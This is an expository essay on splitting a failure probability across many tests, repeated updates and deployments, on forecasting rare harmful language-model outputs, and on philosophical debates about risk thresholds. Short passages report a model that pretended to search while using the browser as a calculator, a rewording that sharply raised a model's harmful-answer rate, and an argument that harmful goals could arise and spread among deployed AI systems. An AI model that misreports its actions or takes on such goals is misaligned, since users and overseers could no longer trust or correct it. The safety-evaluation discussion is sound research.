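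Delta can also be divided among the stages of one analysis. Chernozhukov and colleagues describe a variant that uses 0.005 of a total delta of 0.05 to eliminate clearly inferior policies and the other 0.045 for the final bound. With one good policy and 99 precisely estimated bad ones, the penalty falls from 3.28 to 1.70 standard errors. In their budget data, however, the first stage eliminated nothing, and the lower bound for programs serving young people fell from 0.759 to 0.746 because only 0.045 remained for the final bound. Analysts must decide whether to use the first stage before they see the data.

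Engineers systematically choose unequal shares in chance-constrained planning. The planner looks for the best route whose probability of a collision stays below a limit. Suppose a vehicle's position error has a standard deviation of 10 cm at each of 100 steps, and the limit for the whole trip is 0.01. Equal shares of 0.0001 require a clearance of 37 cm at every step, which may rule out a narrow gate. If the planner gives half of the total to the step at the gate and splits the rest equally, the vehicle needs only 26 cm at the gate and 39 cm everywhere else.

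In 2008 Masahiro Ono and Brian Williams proposed iterative risk allocation, an algorithm that finds such shares automatically. It starts with equal shares and finds the best plan. It then moves risk from the steps where the plan uses less than its share to the steps where it uses all of it, and plans again. It repeats this until the plan stops improving.

The planner can adjust the shares of δ after seeing the plan because the probabilities come from a fixed model of the vehicle. A team testing policies cannot move δ toward candidates that nearly passed, because it would then be choosing δ after seeing the data.

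### Any error, or the number of errors

The union bound's proof also shows that the expected number of failures is at most the sum of the shares. A team could limit only this expected number, and set the limit higher. If each of 100 candidates gets 0.01, the team expects at most one failure and the margins do not widen, but the probability of at least one failure can be 63% or more.

This can be sensible for 100 small changes to advertisements, where each mistake causes a small loss and the losses add up. It would not work in the reinforcement learning proof, where one failed bound can spoil the whole policy, so what matters is the probability that at least one bound fails.

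Methods that exploit dependence protect only against the second kind of harm. If 100 bounds always fail together and each has a δ of 0.01, the probability of any failure is 1%, but the expected number of failures is still 1, because all 100 fail in the same 1% of datasets. In those datasets, a rule that adopts every candidate that passes could make 100 mistakes, while a rule that adopts only one candidate can make at most one.

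### What belongs in the set

The policy in the running example passes when delta is divided among six candidates but fails when it is divided among seven, even though the seventh candidate's results provide no information about that policy. Someone therefore has to decide which candidates to include in the division.

The guarantee the team wants partly determines which candidates must share δ. If the team will adopt the best-looking candidate, δ must be divided among all those whose data could have led to their adoption, including any the team tested and quietly dropped. Candidates rejected before the team saw the test data do not count. The 2,949 policies in the text-message study came from a separate and much larger body of data, so the search that produced them used none of δ. Thomas and colleagues split their data for the same reason.

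The number of bounds that must share delta also depends on what is guaranteed. Cho and colleagues include bounds on both outcomes for every policy, which they need if all the bounds are to hold together. Guaranteeing only that no unsafe policy is adopted takes half as many, one per policy, because an unsafe policy violates at least one limit and the rule can adopt it only if the bound for that limit fails.

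No such argument determines which decisions should share a total. If one team tests four candidates and another tests three, each with a total of 0.01, a lead of 0.04 is enough in both. If the company treats them as one set of seven, that lead is not enough for any candidate. Both calculations are correct, but the first allows the company a total of 0.02. Separate totals are reasonable if different people bear the consequences and nobody relies on both results at once. A shared total makes more sense if a single mistake would undo the whole project. Teams have an incentive to make the sets as small as possible, so someone who does not gain from a pass should fix the list before the data arrive.

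## How the risk adds up over repeated deployments

Most teams keep updating a system after they first deploy it, and every update is another chance for a bound to fail. If the policy improvement algorithm in Thomas and colleagues' 2015 paper is run for k rounds, the probability of accepting at least one bad policy is at most kδ, or 1 if kδ is larger than that. The paper mistakenly gave this limit as 2δ. Thomas's dissertation had the right formula, and *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected the paper after a reader pointed out the error. With 20 rounds at δ = 0.05, the correct limit is 100%, which guarantees nothing, while the mistaken formula gives 10%.

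### The incremental algorithm

The repeated version, Daedalus, keeps a list of policies that have passed the safety test, which at first contains only the initial policy. In each round it runs whichever policy on the list looks best, divides the new records between a training set and a test set, and uses them to find and test one candidate, as in the single-round version. If the candidate passes and looks better than everything on the list, the algorithm adds it to the list and empties the test set.

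Each round fails with probability at most δ, so by the union bound the probability of at least one failure in k rounds is at most kδ. Thomas left open whether the slightly lower limit 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ also holds, because the rounds share training data. It would hold despite the shared training data if every round had a completely new test set. Each test would then fail with probability at most δ whatever had happened before, so the probability of k rounds without a failure would be at least (1 − δ)ᵏ. But Daedalus empties its test set only after accepting a candidate, so the data used to test a rejected candidate is used again for the next one, and this argument no longer applies. The two limits are close when kδ is small. For ten rounds at δ = 0.01, they are 10% and 9.6%.

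The experiments used a variant, Daedalus2, which never empties the test set. Its bounds get tighter as the test set grows, but earlier test results influence which policies run and therefore which candidates come next, so later candidates depend slightly on the data used to test them. Thomas and colleagues expected this effect to be much smaller than the conservatism of their concentration inequality, but their theory does not fully cover it.

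So we can learn little about the guarantee from the low error rates mentioned earlier (none on two problems and under 0.6% on Mountain Car). The Mountain Car experiment went up to 900 recorded runs in batches of 50, which makes 18 rounds, and a failure probability of up to 0.05 per round adds up to as much as 0.9. The floor probably helped keep errors low, since it stayed at the initial policy's estimated performance while the policies improved. Repetition clearly improved performance, because better policies produce more informative records about even better policies. With 200 recorded runs and either of the two approximate bounds, Daedalus2 reached an average score between 0.7 and 0.86, compared with about 0.6 for a single round using the same amount of data.

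With a fixed floor of 0.60, replacing a policy that scores 0.70 with one that scores 0.62 does not count as a failure. Raising the floor after each improvement avoids this, but if a team always compares the new version with the current one, performance can drift downwards. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied this drift, which drug regulators call "bio-creep". In their setting, an update is acceptable if it improves at least one measure of accuracy and makes no other measure worse by more than a set margin. With a margin of one percentage point, ten updates in a row could lower accuracy on healthy patients by ten points even if every bound held. In their simulations, bio-creep was common under simple approval rules that test each update at a fixed level. Rules that limited bad approvals over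 the whole series greatly reduced it and still approved most of the good updates.

### A constant delta

Suppose the rounds are independent and each fails with probability exactly 0.01.

| Rounds | Expected number of failures | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 9.6% |
| 69 | 0.69 | just over 50% |
| 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 300 | 3 | 95% |
| 500 | 5 | 99.3% |

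The last column depends on the rounds being independent, but the middle column does not, because the expected number of failures is at most kδ however the rounds are related.

If each round independently fails with probability δ = 0.01, the chance of no failure in k rounds is 0.99ᵏ. This approaches zero as k grows, so a failure is certain in an endless series. A smaller constant δ only delays the failure; at δ = 0.0001, the chance of at least one failure passes one half in round 6,932. Failures are usually rarer in practice because some candidates are good and many bounds fail less often than δ permits. But if rounds are independent and the probability of failure in each stays above some fixed positive number, a failure will still occur eventually.

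### A schedule that never runs out

A team can keep the total below δ, even over an endless series, by making each round's share smaller than the last. The sum of 1/t² over all whole numbers t is π²/6, so the shares

$$\delta_t=\frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2t^2}$$

add up to exactly δ. Tian and Ramdas (2019), in *Online control of the familywise error rate*, use this schedule in some of their simulations. Its advantage over equal shares, as *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (2026) points out, is that nobody has to know the number of tests in advance.

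The price is a margin that keeps growing. This is what happens in the running example with a total of 0.01, if each round has its own 2,000 outcomes:

| Round | Share | Margin | Outcomes needed to pass with a lead of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0061 | 0.036 | 1,590 |
| 2 | 0.0015 | 0.0403 | 2,030 |
| 10 | 0.000061 | 0.049 | 3,030 |
| 100 | 0.00000061 | 0.060 | 4,470 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000000061 | 0.069 | 5,910 |

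The policy that leads by 0.04 passes in the first round but would fail in the second. By round 100, the margin is about 1.8 times as wide as with a constant δ of 0.01. A policy with a true mean of 0.64 then has about a 3% chance of passing, compared with 71% with the constant δ.

*Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* (2020) describes the total as wealth that can only fall, and calls the point after which almost nothing passes "alpha-death". The name fits if the amount of data per round is fixed. If the team can collect more data, candidates can still pass, because each tenfold increase in the number of rounds raises the number of outcomes a candidate needs by only about 1,440.

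The schedule also allocates most of δ to the early rounds, with 61% going to the first round and 94% to the first ten. A team that knows it will stop after 100 rounds can instead give each round 0.0001, which is more than the schedule allocates to any round from round 8 onwards. Any other division is also valid, provided the team fixes it in advance and the shares add up to no more than δ.

When a candidate passes, the team can reuse that round's share of δ in later rounds. If the candidate was better than the baseline, accepting it was not a failure, so its share was not needed. If it was worse, the series already contains a failure, and later failures cannot raise the probability of at least one. Tian and Ramdas prove that this is valid however the tests are related, but in their simulations it helped noticeably only when the good candidates were clustered at the start. Their ADDIS-Spending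 method also avoids spending δ on candidates whose results look clearly poor. It passed many more good candidates, but its guarantee requires tests that are independent, or related only to others close to them in time.

### Reusing the test data

All these totals assume that each bound fails with probability no greater than its assigned share. That may be false if a team keeps testing new versions on the same data, because each result helps the team design the next version. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, analyze this problem when the developer learns only whether each version passed. There are two possible histories after one test and four after two, and each history may lead to a different next version. Over T rounds, the developer could test any of 2ᵀ − 1 versions, and a plain union bound has to cover all of them.

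For ten rounds, that means 1,023 bounds instead of ten. With a total failure probability of 0.01, the margin in the running example is 0.054, compared with 0.042 if each round had 2,000 new outcomes. For 100 rounds it is 0.136 instead of 0.048, because the number of possible versions doubles with every round. Feng and her colleagues narrow the margin by reassigning the shares of versions that pass and by using the tendency of successive versions to make similar errors. In tests, their procedures controlled the error rate and approved considerably more good updates than the plain correction.

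### Selections, uses and copies

Running an accepted policy many times does not use up more δ. Suppose a company accepts a policy at δ = 0.01 and runs it on 10,000 servers, for a billion uses in total. It has made one selection, so the probability of a selection failure is still at most 1%. But if that selection was a mistake, every use on every server repeats it. A policy whose success rate is 0.01 below the baseline's would produce ten million fewer successes.

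If the operators of the 10,000 servers had each chosen a policy from their own data at δ = 0.01, there could be 100 bad choices on average, each affecting 100,000 uses. With the same shortfall of 0.01, the expected loss would be up to 100,000 successes, the same as with a single choice for all the servers. With the single choice, the company would probably lose nothing but might lose ten million successes. With separate choices, it would almost certainly lose some, but the total would probably be close to 100,000.

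Harms on individual uses add up even when the selection was right. The expected number of harms is the number of uses multiplied by the per-use failure rate, so a rate of one in a million over a billion uses means about 1,000 harms. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies this formula to language models and shows that the result depends on how failure is defined, such as whether gibberish counts.

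The expected number of harms differs from the chance of at least one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that receives a million queries a day and gives a harmful answer once in a million. The expected number of harmful answers is one a day, and a footnote treats the chance of at least one as roughly equal to this. If the queries are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63% on any given day and more than 99.9% over a week.

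### Forecasting rare failures

Tests before release usually cover far fewer queries than a model will receive, and queries differ widely in how risky they are. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore estimate a separate probability pᵢ that each query i produces the harmful behavior. The chance of at least one harmful output over n queries is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

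Much of this risk often comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities, and a small test may miss them all. Jones and colleagues forecast these probabilities from a pattern among the most dangerous queries. Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, −ln p for the worst query shrinks by a roughly constant factor. For example, if the worst query in 100 has a probability of one in a million and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of one in 100,000, then −ln p has fallen from 13.8 to 11.5, a factor of 5/6. Continuing the pattern gives about 1 in 3,000 for the worst query in 100,000. They fit this pattern to the ten most dangerous queries in the test.

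Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. When they started from 1,000 queries, their forecasts of the chance that at least one output would match a specific harmful answer were typically off by about a factor of 20. They did not test the method on billions of queries, and they assume that users will ask the same kinds of questions as those in the test.

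Later methods need fewer samples to estimate the probability for a single query. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then reweight the results to recover the original model's rate, much as Thomas and colleagues reweight recorded runs. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) estimates rates down to about 1 in 100,000 from about 1,000 labeled samples, by reversing and exaggerating the changes that safety training made to a model. Of its 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and devotes more samples to partial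 answers that seem likely to become harmful.

In an OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often new models would misbehave after release. They took real conversations with earlier models, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehavior. Their forecasts for GPT-5-series models were generally within a factor of two to five of the later rates. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was on using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the actual rate was 35.2. Over a billion turns, those rates give 17,000 and 352,000 cases. Williams and colleagues also point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to show up in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it there is just under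 10%, yet it would happen about 100 times over a billion conversations.

### Copies that share a flaw

Multiplying an average rate by the number of uses can mislead when the uses share a hidden cause. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a flaw that causes harm once in 1,000 uses, and that otherwise it never causes harm. Over a million uses, there is a 99% chance of no harm and a 1% chance of about 1,000 harms. The average rate is 1 in 100,000, so the expected number of harms is ten, and treating the uses as independent at that rate would make at least one harm seem almost certain.

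Copies of one model have the same weights, so they are all vulnerable to the same dangerous inputs. They do not always fail at the same moment, because each copy samples its answers at random. Angell and colleagues found that an innocent-looking rewording of one request raised the probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 model would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. If such a wording spread among users, the failure rate of every copy would rise at once.

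Shared flaws also make backups less useful. Two monitors that each miss 1% of dangerous outputs will both miss 1 in 10,000 if their errors are independent, but 1 in 100 if they are copies that miss the same outputs.

A flaw can also become shared after release. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that an AI system might adopt harmful goals only in rare situations during deployment, and that these goals could then spread. Redwood Research considers this the most plausible near-term way for AI systems to become consistently hostile. If the argument is right, copies that behave independently during testing may not stay independent, and the failure rate measured before release may no longer apply.

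### Failures that cannot be undone

If a company can restore the old policy after a mistake, compensate whoever was harmed and continue, the expected number of mistakes is a reasonable guide to the total harm. If a failure ends the series of deployments, for example through bankruptcy or a death, there is no second failure to count, and the company also loses the gains from all later rounds.

Suppose each round increases a firm's value by 5% but carries an independent 1% chance of destroying the firm. Each round looks attractive, since it raises the expected value by about 4%. After 100 rounds the expected value is 48 times the starting value. But this average combines a 37% chance of a 131-fold gain with a 63% chance of having nothing. For someone who will live through only one such series, the chance of surviving all of it is the more informative figure. If round t destroys the firm with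 probability pₜ, given that the firm has survived until then, that chance is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{k}(1-p_t).$$

A 99% chance of surviving 100 equally risky rounds requires a risk of about 1 in 10,000 in each. A team has a chance of surviving an endless series only if the risks shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. It can shrink the risk of selection failures by demanding more evidence each time, but this doesn't work for harm on individual uses, because the per-use rate is a property of the system. If that rate stays the same, the cumulative risk grows for as long as anyone uses the system, so someone has to make the system safer or eventually retire it.

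The effect of a shared flaw depends on how many failures it takes to cause ruin. If one failure is enough and each of 100 rounds has a 1% risk, the chance of ruin is 63% when the rounds are independent but only 1% when they all fail or succeed together. If ruin requires most copies to fail at once, it is practically impossible when failures are independent, and a shared flaw is the main danger.

### Keeping a lifetime budget

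A team can manage accumulated risk by treating the total failure probability as a budget for the system's whole life. For example, a company that plans to run a system for five years might set a total of 0.05 for that period.

1. Before the first test, the company writes down the period, the total and what counts as a failure. It measures every update against the original baseline as well as the current version, so that small losses cannot accumulate unnoticed.

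2. It divides the total. With 60 monthly updates, each gets about 0.0008, and an update with a lead of 0.04 needs about 2,220 outcomes to pass. With 20 quarterly updates, each gets 0.0025 and needs about 1,870. Updating quarterly reduces the test data needed over five years from about 133,000 outcomes to 37,000. If the company does not know how many updates there will be, it uses a decreasing schedule.

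3. It charges each test to the budget before looking at the results, whether or not the update passes. If it wants to reassign the shares of updates that pass, it writes that rule down in advance.

4. It collects new test data for each update, or pays the higher price of reusing old data.

5. It sets a separate limit on harm per use, based on the expected number of uses across all copies. If it will tolerate 1,000 minor harms over a billion uses, the limit is one in a million, and if the number of uses doubles, the limit halves. An update that must pass both this test and the main one still needs only one share of δ.

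6. It checks whether its users or their requests have changed. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that methods for controlling errors over a series of updates keep their guarantee only if the data come from the same distribution throughout.

7. When the remaining shares are too small for useful updates to pass, it collects more data per update, updates less often or stops. It can also open a new budget, but two five-year budgets of 0.05 allow a failure probability of up to 0.10 over ten years, and the company should report that figure to anyone who relies on the system for that long.

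## Whether the limit applies to each decision or to the whole series

A company with a lifetime budget may have to reject an update because it has already tested many others. If δ is instead fixed for each decision, the same update passes, but the total risk across the series can become large. Moral philosophers faced the same conflict when they asked how absolute prohibitions, which no benefit can justify breaking, apply under uncertainty.

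### Two skiers

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, imagine two skiers heading down different paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless a woman with a rifle shoots that skier first. She believes that she ought to kill a deliberate murderer to save his victims, and that she must never kill an innocent person. She doesn't know whether the skiers realize what they are doing.

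Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three rules for someone who could save others by shooting a person who may be innocent. If any chance of innocence rules out shooting, almost no act is permissible, because nearly every act has some tiny chance of breaking an absolute rule. If only certainty of innocence rules it out, the prohibition will almost never apply. The remaining rule sets a threshold. She may shoot if the chance of innocence is below it, and otherwise must not, however many people she would save.

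Suppose the limit is 5%, and each skier independently has a 5% chance of being innocent. She may shoot either skier alone, but not both, because shooting both has a 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, chance of killing at least one innocent person.

This conflicts with a principle that Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". Under this principle, if it is appropriate to do A whether or not one does B, and appropriate to do B whether or not one does A, then it is appropriate to do both. The "whether or not" clauses exclude cases in which one act changes the effect of the other. For example, cutting either of two wires might defuse a bomb, while cutting both would set it off. The clauses do not exclude the skier case, because shooting one skier has no effect on the other. Philosophers call this conflict the agglomeration problem.

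A δ for each decision is a similar threshold, except that it limits how often the rule accepts a bad policy rather than the probability that a particular act is wrong. The same arithmetic still applies when a team uses the rule twice on separate data with δ = 0.05 each time.

Huemer resolves the conflict by giving up absolute prohibitions. If a certainty of breaking a rule counts against an act with weight W, then a probability p of breaking it counts with weight pW. When each act's benefit outweighs its risk, their combined benefits outweigh their combined risks, so the conflict disappears. The same is true when δ is calculated from the losses at stake, as long as the losses from separate mistakes add up. The agglomeration problem therefore mainly affects people who treat δ as a limit that no benefit can justify exceeding.

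### Applying the limit to the series

The simplest way to keep the threshold is to apply it to a person's acts taken together. The shooter may then shoot either skier, but once she has shot one she must not shoot the other. Patrick Hawley defended roughly this view in 2008.

Huemer objects that applying the limit to the whole series would make criminal justice impossible. Suppose the limit on the chance of punishing an innocent person is 5%, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of that, or 0.005%. Even then, after 1,026 convictions the chance of having punished at least one innocent person exceeds 5%, so the courts would have to stop convicting people.

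It is also unclear whose acts belong to the series. If everyone's acts count, each jury has to allow for the risks that all other juries have taken, and the standard of proof rises towards certainty as more trials take place. If only a juror's own acts count, two people on the same jury could hear the same evidence and have to vote differently, because a new juror may convict at a 95% probability of guilt, while one who has already convicted a defendant with a 4% chance of innocence needs about 99%.

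### Risks to different people

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith in 2008 that constraints of this kind protect individuals, so they depend on what each person can object to. As Huemer understands their position, nobody may impose a risk above the threshold on any particular person, but risks to different people do not add up. The shooter may shoot both skiers because each faces a 5% chance of being killed while innocent, not the combined 9.75%. Courts may also continue to convict, although they will almost certainly punish some innocent people, because the risk to each defendant is small.

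Huemer points out that the problem returns when two acts put the same person at risk. He also describes a soldier who can end a war in any of three ways, each of which saves many more lives than it takes. The soldier can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. He can bomb a building whose 500 occupants have a 10% chance of all being innocent. Or he can let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. If the limit is a 10% risk per person, the soldier must not shoot the man but may destroy a city, because each inhabitant has only a 10% chance of being in the city the computer picks.

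Aboodi, Borer and Enoch's argument, though not about statistical rules, suggests when a limit per decision might be enough. Suppose a company chooses treatment policies for 100 clinics, using separate data for each clinic and δ = 0.01 for each choice. It could have a 63% chance of making at least one bad choice. But a patient who attends only one clinic has at most a 1% risk of getting a bad policy, and this risk does not rise as the company adds clinics.

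If the company instead updates one system 100 times for the same users, each user bears the full 63% risk. Each person also bears the risk of the whole series if a single failure would harm everyone, as when a fault in any of 100 programs could shut down a power grid. In both cases the individualist reply no longer seems to apply, and concern for what each person can object to supports a limit on the series. This is an inference from the argument of Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, who do not draw it themselves.

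In a case like Huemer's example of the cities, a company could release an update that it knows will harm a randomly chosen 1% of its users. No user's risk would exceed 1%, but some users would certainly be harmed. A rule that limits each person's risk therefore also needs to limit the expected number of people harmed.

### Tarsney's threshold

Critics of thresholds also ask why an act should become wrong at one probability rather than another. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney answers by deriving a threshold from a weak principle of rational choice called stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach at least one. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads. Both have a 50% chance of paying at least $1, but only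 the first can pay $2.

In Tarsney's main case, someone has a ticket for a big game but can't remember whether he promised to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. Going to the game is worth 20 to him and painting is worth 5. If he did promise, keeping the promise counts as infinitely good and breaking it as infinitely bad. When the probability that he promised is exactly 0.5, his chances of reaching each level are as follows.

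| Option | At least 5 | At least 20 | Infinitely good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Go to the game | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Painting dominates, so he ought to paint. If the probability of a promise falls to 0.49, going to the game has a 51% chance of being worth at least 20, compared with 49% for painting, and painting no longer dominates. The threshold is therefore 0.5. It falls to 0.4 if he also thinks there is a one in three chance that his team will lose and he will have a bad time.

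These thresholds are too high to settle the choice between a δ of 0.05 and one of 0.001. In the simple cases, the threshold is also the same for telling a white lie and for punishing an innocent person. Tarsney accepts that a judge should not be content with a 49% chance of punishing an innocent person. He presents dominance as a minimum requirement, to which stricter ones could be added, and notes that more uncertainty about the value of the options can bring the threshold close to zero.

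For combined acts, he proposes a principle called Minimalism, which applies the threshold only to single choices. Whether shooting both skiers is permissible then depends on whether each shot is, and the combined probability of 9.75% is irrelevant. He argues that absolute prohibitions apply to each choice separately because they do not allow trade-offs between occasions. For example, someone who must not lie must not do so even to avoid telling five equally bad lies later.

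Jackson and Smith anticipated this argument and asked about a marksman who could kill both skiers with a single bullet. Tarsney replies that the marksman still makes two choices, because he could have shot either skier alone. But if the only possible shot goes through both skiers, he makes only one choice, and its risk is 9.75%. Firing is then wrong, although it would have been permissible if he could have shot the skiers separately. Tarsney admits that this is a real drawback of his view.

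Tarsney thinks any absolutist has to accept a similarly implausible result somewhere. If it is permissible to run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others, then it seems permissible for 1,000 people each to do so once, for one person to do so 1,000 times, and for her to do it all at once by pressing 1,000 buttons, or one master button with the same effect. She is then 99.996% certain to kill at least one innocent person and will kill ten on average. It would be odd to let her press the master button but forbid her to kill exactly ten innocent people to save the same 10,000. Tarsney thinks the least implausible point at which to stop treating the act as permissible is when the separate buttons are removed and only the master button remains.

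Applying δ to each decision separately would make the limit depend on how a company can release its software. Suppose δ is 5% and a company has ten updates, each with an independent 5% chance of being harmful. The chance that at least one is harmful is about 40%. The company could release all ten if it could release them separately, but not if they worked only as a package, even though the danger to users would be no greater.

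### Absolute constraints without a fixed threshold

Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, proves that the difficulty is general. The proof covers any rule that permits some risks and forbids others, and that forbids an act only because the act's own risk exceeds a fixed level. Such a rule can permit a set of acts when applied to each one separately and forbid the same acts when applied to them as a sequence. Measuring risk by expected value or variance instead of probability does not remove the problem.

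Lee-Stronach defends absolute constraints with two rules that avoid this. The first ranks acts by how well they are expected to respect other people, and uses benefits only to break ties. Any increase in the chance of wrongdoing therefore outweighs any benefit. If the baseline were certain to wrong nobody, a team following this rule would never replace it with a policy that might wrong someone.

The second rule caps how much the benefits can count when they conflict with a constraint, and then maximizes expected value. If the benefits can never count for more than a tenth as much as a violation, no amount of benefit can justify a risk above 10%. The cap applies to the total benefit, so it also limits a series of decisions. But expected violations keep adding up while the benefits approach the cap, so this rule seems to forbid a large enough court system, as Huemer objects.

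Martin Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, measures risk by how abnormal an outcome would be, meaning how much explanation it would need. A fatal crash on a short drive by a sober driver would need an explanation, such as failed brakes. On this measure, the risk that at least one of several bad outcomes happens is no greater than the risk of the most normal one. A thousand careful drives can therefore count as safe together if each counts as safe alone. Smith acknowledges the troubling consequence that a very probable outcome could count as negligible.

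His approach would be extremely strict if applied to δ. He gives the example of taking a pill at random from a pile of ten million that contains a few poisoned ones. Picking a poisoned pill needs no special explanation, so the risk is never negligible, however large the pile. A misleading dataset is also an unlucky random draw, so by the same reasoning the risk of a selection failure would not be negligible for any δ above zero.

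### Evading the limit

A team can evade a per-decision limit by splitting one decision into many. Suppose a release consists of ten changes, each with the same evidence as the new policy in the running example. All ten fail if the team divides a δ of 0.01 among them, but they all pass if the team treats each as a separate decision with a δ of 0.01.

Splitting outcomes has a similar effect. In an example from Barrington (2022), *Deontological decision theory*, two commanders want to test identical missiles, each with a 0.4% chance of going astray, and both ignore any outcome with a probability below 0.3%. Boris's missile would hit a building with 100 civilians inside. Doris's would hit one of two buildings, one with 99 civilians inside and the other with 101, with a 0.2% chance of hitting each. Doris may fire because both of her outcomes fall below the threshold, but Boris may not. Any risk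 can fall below the threshold if it is divided among enough outcomes. The aircraft limit of one in a billion has a similar weakness because it applies to each kind of fault. If a manufacturer could classify one fault as ten, it would be allowed ten times the risk.

Barrington instead proposes ruling out acts whose expected "duty value" is too low, then choosing the remaining act with the highest expected value. Dividing an outcome into smaller parts doesn't change the expected value, so Doris would gain nothing from having two buildings.

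A limit on the series prevents the ten-change maneuver if the series includes all ten changes, but it makes what a team may do now depend on what it did before. Two companies might have the same evidence for the same medical device, yet one might have to reject it because it has used up its allowed failure probability on unrelated products. That company could sell the device to the other or set up a subsidiary with a new allowance, and the risk to patients would be the same.

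The choice could matter for AI systems that make many decisions. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes training them with constraints that forbid certain acts however much value they would produce. If the limit applies to each decision, a system that makes a million decisions a day could still break a constraint regularly. If it applies to the whole day, the system might have to refuse a request in the evening that it would have accepted in the morning.

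Tarsney finds it implausible that someone could lose permission to take a risk by using up a lifetime "moral risk budget" on other choices. His objection is strong when the earlier choices affected different people, as with the company's unrelated products. It is weaker when the budget covers one system with the same users throughout, because another update adds to the risk those users have already borne.

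## Checking that the evidence can support the chosen delta

A large possible loss, or a limit that covers a whole series of decisions, can call for a very small δ. A team can set δ to 0.000001, but its data may not support that value. The team can check this by working out how much data such a small δ requires, whether its tests could have revealed a rare harm, and how likely it is that an assumption behind the bound is wrong.

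### The price in data

Suppose a team lowers δ from 0.05 to one in a million. With Hoeffding's bound, the margin becomes about 2.1 times as wide, so the team needs about 4.6 times as much data to keep the same margin. With Chebyshev's inequality, which assumes only a known limit on the variance of the outcomes, the margin becomes about 224 times as wide, and keeping it the same takes 50,000 times as much data.

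Both bounds come from Markov's inequality. Chebyshev's applies it to the squared error of the average, whose expected value is σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation of one outcome. This gives

$$P(|m-\mu|\ge t)\;\le\;\frac{\sigma^2}{nt^2},\qquad\text{so the margin is}\qquad \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n\delta}}.$$

Hoeffding's proof applies Markov's inequality to an exponential of the error instead of its square. An exponential grows much faster than a square, so if its expected value is small, large errors must be extremely rare. But the expected value is small only if single outcomes cannot be enormous, which Hoeffding ensures by assuming that they lie in a fixed range. Without such an assumption, the expected value can be infinite, and the proof fails.

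*Sub-Gaussian mean estimators* (Devroye, Lerasle and colleagues, 2015) notes that Chebyshev's margin is essentially the best possible for a plain average when only the variance is known. For example, suppose a policy scores 0 except once in two million uses, when it scores 1,414 standard deviations. About 0.1% of datasets with 2,000 outcomes will contain that high score. It raises their average by 0.71 standard deviations, which is Chebyshev's margin at δ = 0.001.

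A different estimate avoids most of this cost. The "median of means" splits the data into about ln(1/δ) blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. One freak outcome can spoil only one block, and the median goes badly wrong only if at least half of the blocks do. The proof that Devroye and colleagues give runs as follows:

1. By Chebyshev's inequality, a block's average misses the true mean by more than 2e of its own standard deviations (about 5.4) with probability at most 1/(2e)².
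2. With b blocks, any particular half of them all miss by that much with probability at most (2e)⁻ᵇ.
3. There are at most 2ᵇ ways to choose which blocks miss, so by the union bound the median misses with probability at most 2ᵇ(2e)⁻ᵇ = e⁻ᵇ.
4. With b at least ln(1/δ), this is at most δ.

Three blocks are enough for δ = 0.05, and 14 are enough for a δ of one in a million. The table shows how many outcomes a candidate with a lead of 0.04 needs in order to pass in the running example. The calculations use a standard deviation of 0.5, the largest possible for outcomes between 0 and 1.

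| δ | Hoeffding | Median of means | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 940 | 13,900 | 3,130 |
| 0.001 | 2,160 | 32,300 | 156,000 |
| 0.000001 | 4,320 | 64,700 | 156 million |

The median of means needs many samples even when δ is fairly large, but the number it needs grows with the logarithm of 1/δ, as Hoeffding's does. It does not require outcomes to lie in a fixed range, although the team must still know roughly how large the variance is to compute the margin. The team must also fix δ before splitting the data, because δ determines the number of blocks. Devroye and colleagues prove that when the variance is completely unknown, no single estimate can achieve this kind of precision for a whole range of δ at once.

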